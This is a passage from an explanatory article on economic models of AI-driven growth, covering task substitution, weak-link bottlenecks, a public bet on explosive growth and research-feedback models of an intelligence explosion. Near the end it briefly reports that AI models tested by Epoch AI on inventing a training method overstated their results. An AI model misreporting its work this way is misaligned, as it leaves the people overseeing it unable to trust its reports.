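In the model, AI speeds up research only by making the economy richer, which increases spending on research. Even in the extreme scenario, this raises the stock of ideas by just 0.6 percent by 2030. The new ideas do not improve AI, so any self-improvement has to be included in the assumed path of *a*. According to Anthropic, more than one of the economists who reviewed the model thought it might underestimate how much AI could accelerate technological progress. Others doubted that occupations exposed to AI will shrink at all, or saw the extreme scenario as a thought experiment.

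### Outdated AI or unrealistic adoption?

Critics of the low estimates say the estimates are based on older, less capable AI. Acemoglu's inputs come from studies published in 2023 and early 2024, when AI mostly suggested replies or drafted text for a person to edit. As of late 2026, AI can complete some programming tasks that take a person days.

The starting values in Korinek and colleagues' model support this criticism. They estimate that in mid-2026 AI affected 14 percent of tasks, that people used it in 10 percent of the instances of those tasks, and that it raised the logarithm of productivity in each instance by 0.30 to 0.45. Multiplying these figures together and by labour's share of income gives a TFP gain so far of 0.25 to 0.38 percent, roughly 40 to 60 percent of what Acemoglu expects over a decade. This result is rough because the productivity gain is an assumption based on trials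 and leading firms, but AI would have to stop spreading soon for Acemoglu's total to be right.

Critics say the high estimates assume implausibly fast adoption. The same starting values imply that people did only 1.4 percent of all work with AI in mid-2026. The table shows how fast that share would have to grow to reach each scenario's level at the start of 2030.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
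|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work done with AI, start of 2030 | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Growth needed each year from mid-2026 | 1.3-fold | 1.8-fold | 2.4-fold |

Electric motors' share of the power in US factories took about two decades to grow tenfold. The extreme scenario requires a twentyfold increase in three and a half years. AI can spread faster than electric motors because firms don't have to rebuild their premises to use it, and individuals have taken up chatbots very quickly. Firms have been slower. In late 2025, 18 percent of US firms used AI, and most of those used it for few tasks. They also have to check AI systems' work, because the systems are still unreliable on short tasks.

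The substantial scenario is easier to defend than Acemoglu's figure. It requires AI use to keep nearly doubling each year but assumes only moderate gains per task. The extreme scenario is much harder to defend for 2030 because it requires better AI, very fast adoption and a large supply of capital at the same time, and probably AI that can manage much of its own introduction into firms.

Korinek told Axios that the next year or two will show how fast AI is improving and spreading. The model projects that people will do about 2, 4 or 7 percent of all work with AI by the start of 2028, depending on the scenario. Current surveys are poorly suited to distinguishing these scenarios, because many of them count the firms that use AI instead of measuring how much work those firms do with it.

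## Does work that is not automated hold growth back?

In the extreme scenario for 2030, AI makes most cognitive work cheap, but the economy still needs people to build, repair and provide care. One of the main disagreements between economists who expect growth of a few percent a year and forecasters who expect 30 percent is how much this remaining work limits growth. The answer depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks and on how quickly machines take over the remaining tasks.

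### How high output can rise

Suppose output comes from many tasks, combined with a constant elasticity:

*Y* = [sum of α*ᵢ* × *Yᵢ*^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where *Yᵢ* is the amount of task *i* that gets done and α*ᵢ* is its importance. Machines then make some tasks free and unlimited. Those tasks used to account for a share *s* of all costs, and people go on doing the same amount of everything else. If σ is below one, the exponent inside the brackets is negative, so an unlimited task adds nothing to the sum. Only the other tasks' part of the sum remains, which is 1 − *s* of the old total, and output rises by a factor of

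(1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1−σ))

At σ = 0.5, output can grow by a factor of at most 1/(1 − *s*). It can double if half of all costs disappear and rise tenfold if 90 percent do. Similarly, a traveller who spends half of each journey in the air could make at most twice as many journeys if flights took no time. At σ = 1 there is no limit, and a single free task makes output infinite.

The ceiling is higher if the people who did the automated tasks move to the remaining ones. If labour is the only input and the newcomers are as productive as the people already doing those tasks, each remaining task gets 1/(1 − *s*) times as much labour. Output rises by that factor again, so the exponent becomes 1/(1 − σ).

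| Share of costs that becomes free | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Displaced workers do nothing* | | | |
| 50% | 1.3 times | 2 times | 8 times |
| 90% | 2.7 times | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| *Displaced workers move to the remaining tasks* | | | |
| 50% | 2.7 times | 4 times | 16 times |
| 90% | 27 times | 100 times | 10,000 times |

These limits apply to the level of output, so an economy can grow very fast before it reaches a distant one. If output can rise a hundredfold, it can grow at 30 percent a year for more than 17 years.

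### Weak links in the US economy

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call the tasks that hold output back "weak links". They start with software, which makes up about 2 percent of US GDP. If AI made everything that software does infinitely productive, GDP would rise by about 2 percent at an elasticity of 0.5, and by about 1 percent at their preferred value of 0.3. AI has advanced furthest in programming, but on this reasoning even complete success there would raise total output only slightly.

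Jones and Tonetti estimate how much automation has contributed to growth by combining official data on the US private business sector from 1950 to 2023 with data on five industries. Because the official data do not show which tasks machines do, they had ChatGPT list the essential tasks in each sector and estimate how far firms had automated each one in each decade. By these estimates, machines did 33 percent of the business sector's tasks in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. Firms automated about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year.

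Jones and Tonetti then split TFP growth into two parts:

TFP growth = baseline + capital's share of income × machines' lead

The baseline covers people getting better at their tasks and all other sources of progress. Machines' lead is how much faster machines improve than people do. In the business sector, TFP growth of 1.2 percent a year is the sum of a baseline of −0.1 points and 35 percent of a 3.6-point lead. People have barely improved at the tasks they still do. A graduate today without a computer is probably not much better at writing essays than a graduate in 1950.

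Most TFP growth since 1950 depended on moving more and more tasks from slowly improving people to quickly improving machines. If firms had used the improving machines only for tasks already automated in 1950, at least 87 percent of that growth would not have happened, because spending on those tasks would have shrunk to almost nothing.

The weakest part of this accounting is ChatGPT's count. If the true rate of automation were half as high, machines' minimum lead in the business sector would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1, and the main finding for the whole economy would no longer hold. The calculation also assumes that firms tend to automate the tasks with the highest labour costs first, which is plausible but untested.

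### Two simulated futures

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model, so that automation produces more ideas and ideas produce more automation. In one simulation, machines keep the 3.6-point lead they have had in the business sector. Growth then rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed at 2 percent.

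In the other simulation, machines everywhere improve as they have in the computer industry, where their lead is 9.5 points. Growth starts at 4.2 percent a year, about twice the starting rate in the slower simulation. It passes 6 percent by 2030 and comes close to 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need a person.

Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that people will probably do for decades, such as running a kindergarten class, rewiring an old building or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. If some tasks are never automated, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people improve at them. In the slower simulation, however, this limit makes no visible difference for 75 years. For this century, the speed of automation matters much more than whether every task is eventually automated.

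Even the faster simulation is slow by the standards of many AI researchers. To cut the human share of tasks from 19 percent to 1 percent within ten years, firms would have to automate a quarter of the remaining tasks every year. That is 15 times the historical rate in the business sector and six times the rate in the computer industry. Bayesian Investor (2026), in a blog post on the paper titled *weak links and limits to economic growth*, objects that the simulation is too slow, and expects automation to come soon enough to raise growth to at least 30 percent by 2040. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the disagreement between the two groups to economists' belief in weak links. But two people who agreed on the elasticity could still make forecasts that differ by decades if one projected past rates of automation and the other projected AI's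 abilities.

### Which elasticity applies?

Jones and Tonetti assume, rather than estimate, the elasticity of 0.3 between tasks. They argue that the elasticity between capital and labour must be higher, because it also reflects firms handing whole tasks over to machines. Estimates for capital and labour therefore set an upper limit on the elasticity between tasks. Gechert, Havranek and colleagues obtained an average of 0.3 after their corrections, a 2025 study by the economist Young gives about 0.4 to 0.5, and one by Oberfield and Raval gives 0.5 to 0.7. The higher of these limits allow the 0.5 that Korinek and colleagues use, and Oberfield and Raval's range even allows the roughly 0.6 in GATE.

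Such small differences can change the ceiling a great deal. When 90 percent of costs disappear, it is about 12 times as high at 0.6 as at 0.3. Jones and Tonetti test other values in their historical accounting, and the results change moderately, but their simulations of the future use only 0.3.

Their best evidence that the elasticity is below one comes from computers. A chip now holds 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of US business income that goes to computers fell from 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent. If computing could easily replace other inputs, people would have spent a larger share of their money on it as it got cheaper. This evidence is more informative than most estimates of the elasticity, which rest on modest price changes, because the fall in the price of computing is closer to what AI might achieve for other work.

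Past computers could not take over most of the tasks around them, though, and the elasticity may depend on how much time people have to rearrange their work. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* describes research that consists of summarising papers and pipetting fluids into test tubes. The elasticity within that experiment is practically zero, because someone still has to pipette however many summaries AI writes. But a laboratory with unlimited free analysis may choose experiments that need less pipetting, which would make the elasticity higher over a whole field.

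A further difficulty is that the list of tasks in Jones and Tonetti's model never changes. An invention in the model is a new way of doing an old task, as when farmers went from hand tools to ox ploughs to tractors steered by satellite. If every task is essential, adding a new one can lower output. New products clearly don't do this, since people can ignore the ones they don't want. Jones and Tonetti tried a version with new products and found that it was much more complicated and gave many of the same predictions. An elasticity measured on the work of the past 70 years is still the best available starting point for the next ten years, but it is a poor guide to an economy where most of the products, and the tasks behind them, don't exist yet.

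### Five conditions for double-digit growth

Moll and Imas accept that growth could explode in theory. They add automation to a textbook growth model, choose innocent-looking numbers, and get an explosion. They also expect AI's abilities to go on improving very quickly. What they doubt is that five conditions will all hold in the next 10 to 15 years:

1. AI automates work fast and throughout the economy.
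2. People keep spending heavily on what AI has automated.
3. Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyber incidents do not destroy economic value.
5. AI automates research, and technology improves explosively.

They consider growth of 4 to 5 percent a year a much more reasonable baseline than 10 percent, though they stress that the uncertainty is enormous and that this is not a forecast.

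The first condition could fail because of rules and procedures as well as technology. In Mounk's interview *Luis Garicano on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, Garicano points out that AI can invent any number of cancer drugs, but each still has to go through years of clinical trials and regulatory approval.

The second condition involves consumers' tastes. In Patel's interview *Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, Imas describes a "relational sector" of goods and services that people value partly because a human was involved. If machines made everything else abundant, people might spend most of their money on this sector. Trammell's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* shows that even a mild taste for a few such things can keep labour's share of income high. Once a machine-made good is plentiful enough, each doubling of its quantity cuts the value of one more unit by more than half. But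 Trammell doubts that labour's share will stay high in the long run, because many things other than human work will also stay scarce, and time spent at a concert with human performers can't be spent on something machines may do far better.

On the third condition, a model by the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde shows how much growth depends on investment. According to EconoTimes' *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%* (2026), the model's annual growth rate is either 11.7% or 2.2%, depending on how saving responds to automation.

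Weak links also make the fourth condition more important than it looks. Charles Jones notes that they delay the benefits of AI but may bring the risks sooner, because an attacker can do great harm by breaking a single link, such as the financial system.

The fifth condition is not necessary, so Moll and Imas are too strict in requiring all five. In Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation, growth passes 30 percent without any technological progress if machines that replace workers are cheap enough. But an economy without the fifth condition would need much more of the first and the third.

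### What free cognitive work would add

A calculation by Jones and Tonetti provides a check on the 4 to 5 percent baseline. About two-thirds of US GDP goes to labour, and they suppose that half of this pays for cognitive tasks, which AI makes free. At an elasticity of 0.3, output rises by less than a fifth. This assumes that the displaced workers stay idle. The table adds cases where they move to the remaining human tasks, doubling the labour available for them, and where investors also add capital.

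| Output, compared with no AI | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaced workers do nothing | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| They move to the remaining human tasks | 1.5 times | 2 times | 4.7 times |
| Investors also double the capital stock | 2.4 times | 3 times | 6.8 times |
| Capital becomes unlimited | 3.2 times | 6 times | 54 times |

If growth without AI is 2 percent a year, 15 years of 4.5 percent growth would leave output 1.4 times as high as it would otherwise have been, and 15 years of 10 percent growth would leave it 3.1 times as high. At an elasticity of 0.3, free cognitive work is more than enough for 4.5 percent growth, Moll and Imas's baseline, but it is enough for 10 percent only if capital is practically unlimited. At an elasticity of 0.5, free cognitive work and a doubled capital stock are almost enough for 10 percent.

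The table assumes that former lawyers and programmers are as good at nursing and building as existing nurses and builders, which raises its growth estimates. It also leaves out robots and faster innovation, which would increase growth. Double-digit growth for 15 years would therefore require at least one of the following: an elasticity well above 0.3 together with heavy investment, capable robots, much faster innovation, or almost unlimited capital.

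### The bet

Moll has bet money on slow growth. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the fast-growth side wins if US real GDP per person rises at least 15 percent above its previous peak within a year by the end of 2033. Measuring from the peak rules out a rebound from a recession, and only human beings count as persons. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others put up $60,000 in August 2026, against $240,000 from Moll and Andrew Ho. By November, according to EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had joined the fast-growth side. Robin Hanson had joined the slow-growth side, although his growth modes predict an economy that doubles every week or two.

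At odds of four to one, the bet is fair to someone who puts the probability at 20 percent, so it shows little more than that one party's estimate is above that figure and the other's is below it. Even that understates the fast-growth side's belief, because the winnings would matter less to people whom a booming economy had already made much richer.

A win for Moll would also leave much of the argument unresolved. Growth of 12 percent a year from 2031 would contradict his and Imas's view but win him the bet. Even the extreme scenario might not settle it, because its GDP growth of 15.4 percent in 2030 comes to 14.9 percent per person if the population grows by 0.4 percent a year.

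### Can automation outrun the bottlenecks?

Those who expect faster growth mostly accept that the elasticity is below one. Potlogea and Ho build this assumption into GATE and still conclude that economists overrate cost disease. GATE usually produces a large acceleration even when bottlenecks are much tighter than the default.

The ceiling formula shows roughly how automating only 30 percent of tasks can be enough for such fast growth. If those tasks become free, the elasticity is 0.6, and the displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, output can rise 2.4-fold. This adds less than two percentage points a year to growth if it takes 50 years, but is enough for growth of almost 20 percent a year if it takes five. GATE's planner invests so much that automation happens quickly, and AI takes over more tasks, raising the ceiling, before output reaches it. The result therefore depends at least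 as much on the planner's implausibly high investment as on the elasticity.

Potlogea and Ho admit that no single model can include every bottleneck, but they warn that a modeller who keeps adding bottlenecks until growth looks reasonable may just be forcing the model to give the expected answer.

Bottlenecks also create an incentive to remove them. When people spend more on the remaining human tasks, wages for those tasks rise, and so does the profit from a machine that can do them. In Jones and Tonetti's own model, firms automate a task once wages are high enough to make the machine cheaper. A task is therefore unlikely to stay human merely because nobody has bothered to automate it. This incentive does little where the obstacle is a law, a customer's wish for human company, or the time a clinical trial takes.

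### Evidence that would separate the views

Spending shares are the most direct evidence on the elasticity. When some tasks become cheaper relative to the rest, the ratio of spending on them to spending on everything else changes by a factor of

(relative price)^(1−σ)

After a tenfold fall in price, that ratio drops to 20 percent of its old level if σ is 0.3, and to 32 percent if σ is 0.5. It stays the same if σ is 1 and rises if σ is above 1. Economists would have to track the same tasks over time, because total spending on AI can also grow when AI takes on new work. Computers' share of income rose in the late 1990s before it fell, possibly because computers were taking on new work.

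Translation would be a good case to follow, since AI has already made it very cheap. Garicano reports that the number of translators has not dropped. But employment alone is not enough to determine the elasticity, because customers may be buying far more translation at the lower price, or may still be paying people to check the machine's output.

Whichever side is right, the prices of care, repairs and building work should rise relative to the price of software, because every model with an elasticity below one implies it. If weak links are as hard to automate as Jones and Tonetti assume, these prices will keep rising for decades, while if high wages quickly lead firms to automate this work, they will level off and then fall, starting with the jobs that robots can do first.

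The pace of automation outside software would show how fast the weak links are disappearing. Firms in the business sector have automated about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, and those in retail slightly less. A rate above 5 percent in shops, hospitals and building firms would exceed the computer industry's average since 1987 and would be strong evidence against projecting the historical pace forward. Rapid progress in programming is much weaker evidence, because programming was already automating quickly and accounts for a small share of costs.

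Output is a slower and less reliable test. Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?* reports that the 2026 scenario model puts US GDP in 2030 at $36.3 trillion in the substantial scenario and $44.4 trillion in the extreme one, at 2025 prices. GDP near the higher figure would show that bottlenecks had not prevented double-digit growth. Low GDP would be harder to interpret, because slow adoption of AI by firms could also explain it. Moll and Imas add that GDP may miss part of what people gain from AI, and Trammell argues that GDP's flaws as a measure of prosperity will probably matter more in future than they have so far.

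## Does automated research outrun diminishing returns?

Automation much faster than in the past would probably require AI that does research, especially on AI itself. Better AI could then help build even better AI. But researchers tend to make the easy improvements first, so later ones take more work. Whether growth explodes depends on which effect is stronger.

### Three paths from one equation

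Let *S* be the quality of AI software, measured by how much work it gets out of a given chip. In a semi-endogenous growth model, *S* grows at the rate

δ × *R* × *S*^(−β)

where *R* is research effort and δ is a constant. The parameter β measures diminishing returns: once software is 1 percent better, it takes about β percent more research to keep up the same growth rate. With a fixed number of researchers, growth slows whenever β is above zero.

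Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When software becomes twice as good, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so *R* rises in proportion to *S*. The growth rate of *S* is then proportional to

*S*^(1−β)

If β is below 1, growth speeds up until *S* becomes infinite at a finite date. If β is 1, growth is steady and exponential. If β is above 1, growth slows down even though AI does all the research. The table shows how many years each improvement takes if the first doubling takes six months.

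| Total improvement in software | β = 0.8 | β = 1 | β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 32 times | 1.9 | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| About 1,000 times | 2.9 | 5 | 10 |
| About 1 million times | 3.6 | 10 | 50 |
| Infinite | 3.9 | never | never |

Software can't improve forever, so β must eventually rise above 1. A value below 1 today therefore implies a period of acceleration but doesn't determine how long it lasts.

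### Feedback through the whole economy

AI can also help to design chips, improve other technologies and produce goods. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, combine these channels and find that growth becomes explosive if

f_Y + f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_A/((1 − α)β_A) > 1

Each f is the share of tasks that AI does: f_Y in producing goods and services, f_S in software research, f_H in hardware research and f_A in research on all other technology. Each kind of research has its own β, and α is capital's share of income.

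The terms are easiest to understand by supposing that the amount of work AI does rises by 1 percent:

- Software research effort rises by f_S percent, because AI does that share of it, and software eventually improves by f_S/β_S percent.
- Chips improve by f_H/β_H percent for the same reason.
- Output rises by f_Y percent, because AI does part of the production and investment in other capital keeps pace.
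- General technology improves by f_A/β_A percent. Dividing by 1 − α adds the extra capital that a more productive economy builds.

Better software and better chips let AI do more work, and a richer economy can buy more chips. If a 1 percent increase leads, through these combined effects, to a further increase of more than 1 percent, each increase will be larger than the last.

Davidson and colleagues use a β of 1 for software, 0.2 for hardware and 3.1 for general research. With these values, the hardware term alone reaches 1 when AI does 20 percent of hardware research. If AI does the same share of software and hardware research, the total reaches 1 at 17 percent, and if it does the same share of everything, at 13 percent. Even in the last case, hardware research accounts for two-thirds of the total.

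These thresholds are low, but an economy just above one of them would accelerate too slowly for anyone to notice. The simple sum also corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of one between tasks. A lower elasticity creates bottlenecks, but Davidson and colleagues find that these do not prevent an explosion if automation advances fast enough.

A simulation based on trends in AI progress assumes that AI does all software research and 5 percent of the work in every other sector. Output then becomes infinite within six years. With the simulation's values, the sum is about 1.3, of which software contributes exactly 1. Software alone would therefore produce steady growth, and the other sectors make growth explosive even though AI does little of their work. The largest assumption is that AI already does all software research when the six years begin.

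### Where the values of β come from

The figures for hardware and general research come from Nicholas Bloom and colleagues' *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). The number of transistors on a chip grew by about 35 percent a year for decades while research effort grew by about 7 percent a year, so β is 7/35, or 0.2. At that value, researchers need only 15 percent more effort to maintain the same growth rate after the number of transistors has doubled. For the US economy, with a β of 3.1, they need almost nine times as much effort after productivity has doubled.

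For software, researchers usually estimate *r*, the number of times software doubles when total research to date doubles. β is 1/*r* if researchers working at the same time do not duplicate one another's work. The table combines estimates from Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) and Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026).

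| Type of software | *r* | β |
|---|---|---|
| Chess engines | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Image recognition | 1.3 to 1.4 | 0.7 to 0.8 |
| Language models | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| Problem solvers | 3.5 | 0.3 |

The margins of error are wide. For language models, *r* could be anywhere from 1.1 to 3.2. The estimates also attribute all the progress to researchers, although the computation available for their experiments grew over the same period. After allowing for limits on experiments, Forethought, a research organisation, cites a range of 0.5 to 2, which corresponds to a β from 2 down to 0.5. The next table shows how the results of Davidson and colleagues change across this range, taking α as one third.

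| β, software | β, hardware | Automation needed everywhere | Sum in the six-year simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 13% | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 12% | 2.3 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 14% | 0.8 |
| 1 | 1 | 29% | 1.1 |

The software estimate barely affects the 13 percent threshold but determines whether the simulated economy explodes. The threshold depends mostly on hardware, where past progress was unusually steady. Forethought lowers the hardware return from 5 to 3 because human thinking makes up only about 60 percent of the inputs to hardware research. If f_H counts only that part, the threshold for hardware research alone rises from 20 to 33 percent. Better chip designs also have no effect until someone manufactures them.

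Forethought puts the chance that AI progress would accelerate after full automation at about 50 percent if only software improves, 75 percent if chip designs improve too, and 90 percent if robots also build the chip factories. These odds leave out human decisions to slow down. Companies sometimes make such decisions. For example, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning after an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

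### More researchers or better ones?

In the basic equation, enough copies of a mediocre AI researcher can replace an excellent one. Tadepalli finds this implausible, since no number of first-year students would do better AI research than the person who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models. His model therefore separates efficiency, the amount of research AI gets out of each chip, from capability, the share of research tasks AI can do. With a fixed number of chips and people, an explosion requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the people doing the remaining tasks limit progress. If only capability improves, the same chips are spread over more and more tasks.

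Tadepalli estimates the return on efficiency by dividing its growth rate by that of research staff. Efficiency grew by 0.92 log units a year (2.5-fold) and staff by 0.86 (2.4-fold), so the return is 1.07, barely above the threshold of 1. The return on capability is 3.45. When Tadepalli varied all the inputs at random, both returns exceeded 1 in 49 percent of cases. He warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion.

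The rate of efficiency progress accounts for more of the uncertainty than all other inputs combined. The fall in the price of running a model at a fixed level of performance suggests that efficiency rises 3.2-fold a year. But one study retrained older designs with and without particular innovations, and found that most of the gains from 2012 to 2023 depended on the growing scale of training. Only a 2.6-fold gain over the period was independent of scale. That figure implies a return of about 0.1, far too low for an explosion. Past gains are therefore a doubtful guide to what researchers could achieve with a fixed stock of chips.

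The capability estimate is probably too high, because much research is less clearly defined and harder to score than METR's tasks. Tadepalli derives the estimate from METR's time horizons and task lengths, which imply that each doubling of the horizon automates 60 percent of the research work still left to people. Three doublings, which take about 13 months at the rate since 2023, would leave people with 6 percent of the work they had at the start.

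### Limits on working in parallel

Growth models usually assume that enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell (2026) disputes this in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, using the example of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity within ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them, test them and then start again.

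AI research has similar limits. Some calculations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more runs at once but do not make each run arbitrarily short. A million AI researchers also need a million useful tasks, and many will repeat one another's work if they all share the same blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than Einstein and Bohr did.

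Trammell adds the technology for dividing and coordinating research as a separate input. If this technology improves at least as fast as research effort grows, the usual result holds. If it improves more slowly than research effort grows but faster than technology in general, the explosion still happens but takes longer. If it improves only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

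Nobody has measured which of these applies. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time and recording when adding agents stops helping. He expects AI systems to be easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with everything the others know. Easier coordination could produce a large one-time gain, but it would not remove the limit.

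The equations above treat improvement as continuous, but developers improve AI in steps, each of which may take months. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) proves that capability can become infinite at a finite date only if the time per step shrinks towards zero fast enough.

He illustrates this with an older model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. In the model, AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Speed becomes infinite after four years. But if no doubling can take less than three months, computers after four years are only 32 times as fast as at the start.

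Growth can still be faster than exponential when steps have a minimum length, provided each step brings a larger proportional gain than the last. Ord considers this outcome much more likely than a true singularity. A 32-fold improvement in four years would be a very large change, so his argument is more about how an explosion would end than about whether one could begin.

### Experiments and other bottlenecks in research

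Automated AI researchers need computation both to run and to test their ideas. Tadepalli's model leaves out the computation used for testing, which he calls one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated how easily research labour can replace computation, and their results range from not at all to quite easily. If labour cannot replace computation, the AI researchers in a data centre would spend most of their time waiting for results.

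OpenAI's researchers seem to value computation at least as much as colleagues. In a survey, OpenAI asked them what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30 percent of their team's computation or, in a separate question, 40 percent of its staff.

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, calculates how much bottlenecks of all kinds limit research. In his model, a laboratory with a fixed budget divides its money between tasks for people and tasks for machines, which include microscopes and particle accelerators as well as computers. At an elasticity of 0.5, if machines become infinitely good at everything they can do, research speeds up by a factor of

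1 / [*h* × (1 − *m*)]²

where *m* is machines' share of research spending at the start, about a third, and *h* is the fraction of today's human tasks that people still do.

| Share of human research tasks that machines take over | Maximum speed-up |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 90% | 225 times |

If AI can do only half of the tasks that machines do now, and takes over none from people, the limit on acceleration falls from 2.25 to 1.44. A tenfold acceleration requires machines to take over about half of human research tasks, however productive the machines are. Beyond that point, the productivity improvement needed falls quickly as machines take over more tasks. At 80 percent of human tasks, a tenfold improvement is enough.

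The evidence for an elasticity of 0.5 comes from a study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields that compared teams of people with one another, not with machines. Jones points out that his computer does in a minute a calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced nearly that fast. Both arguments are suggestive, but computers never took over choosing questions or interpreting results. Jones expects much larger gains in pure mathematics and software design, which consist almost entirely of thinking, than in drug development.

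Jones's figures are for an initial jump in the rate of progress. Unless better technology leads to more research, diminishing returns gradually bring growth back to its old rate. A permanent fourfold increase in research effort would eventually leave software about four times as good as it would otherwise have been, but general productivity only about 56 percent higher. Jones adds that bottlenecks in the economy would further limit the effect on total output.

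### What AI companies measured in 2026

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. To produce the estimate, Anthropic divided the work into 378 task categories, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI had automated each.

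Even if AI did all of the work it leads, a 26 percent share would add only 0.26 to the explosion condition. AI would also have to do about 15 percent of hardware research to bring the total to 1. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings, so the level is uncertain, but the rise over six months is too large to dismiss as noise.

Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's agents now put in 3.1 working days for every eight hours of human labour, though as recently as June they did less work than people. Agent hours are not equivalent to human hours, and the agents rarely did high-level planning. According to OpenAI's November figures, agents working alone succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35 percent of those that involved launching them. Bottleneck models assume this pattern, in which machine labour is abundant for some tasks and the rest depend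 on scarce human attention.

Tests of original research gave weaker results. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, despite running thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better but already knew of the method, so their scores are weaker evidence of an ability to invent. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology describes a test in which agents did all the engineering for two research papers, but reviewers rejected both papers for poor judgement.

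AI can nevertheless speed up research a great deal without inventing much. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. According to Globaia's summary of the assessment, METR ruled out faster growth in training computation as a cause, and the gain came mainly from AI helping researchers, not from AI working alone. The doubling shows that AI now contributes substantially to its own development, but not that β is below 1, because better tools would give research a one-time speedup even if β were well above 1. Stronger evidence that β is below 1 would be efficiency improving faster and faster while the supply of chips and staff stays about the same.

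### Why the 2026 scenario model finds so little

Korinek is an author of both the paper with the six-year explosion and the scenario model in which AI raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6 percent by 2030, even in the extreme case. The results differ because AI in the scenario model only increases funding for research and does none itself.

A rough calculation shows why this channel is weak. Suppose ideas normally raise productivity by 1 percent a year, and the extreme scenario increases research spending by an average of 15 percent over three and a half years. The additional ideas raise productivity by 1 × 0.15 × 3.5, or about 0.5 percent. Even if research effort doubled in mid-2026 and stayed at that level, productivity would be only about 3.5 percent higher by 2030.

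For most technologies, then, a few years is too short for additional research to change output much. AI software is the likely exception, because it improves much faster than other technologies and developers can use better versions almost at once. The scenario model includes this improvement only through its assumptions, so its 0.6 percent result is not evidence against an explosion in AI research. A reader who expects one would need to choose higher values for AI's reach and productivity in 2030, and also explain how firms could adopt the better systems in time.

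## Expert forecasts, markets and the record so far

Every model described so far omits something its builders consider important. Researchers can instead ask well-informed people for forecasts, which can take into account the models, their omissions and whatever else the forecasters know. Modellers also use their own judgment to adjust their models' results. When the AI Futures Project published its model in December 2025, Eli Lifland set his own median about a year and a half later than the model's, mainly to allow for undiscovered mistakes. He had made a similar adjustment to the *AI 2027* model, and by December he thought his adjusted date looked more accurate than that model's.

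Expert forecasts are very sensitive to how the question is worded. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median date for AGI was 2047 when it was defined as machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 when it was defined as machines that can do every occupation. The two definitions are close, since an occupation is little more than a set of tasks. Answers also changed when the survey asked for the year in which a milestone would become 50 percent likely, instead of its probability by a given year. Gaps this large suggest that most respondents had not thought much about the question.

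Few people know both AI and economics well. An engineer who trains language models may not know why electricity took forty years to raise productivity, and an economist who does know may have a poor sense of what AI will soon be able to do.

### The 2026 survey of economists and AI experts

In its survey, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to reduce these problems by describing future AI in detail and paying people to think about it. The questions took eight hours on average, and experts earned $100 an hour. Only about 3 percent of the 4,866 experts it contacted finished. The respondents were 69 economists (24 of whom worked on AI), 52 AI experts from companies and policy organisations, 401 members of the public and 38 "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly about world politics.

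Respondents estimated the probability of each of three scenarios for AI in 2030. AI counted as able to do a task only if it could do it as cheaply and reliably as people do today.

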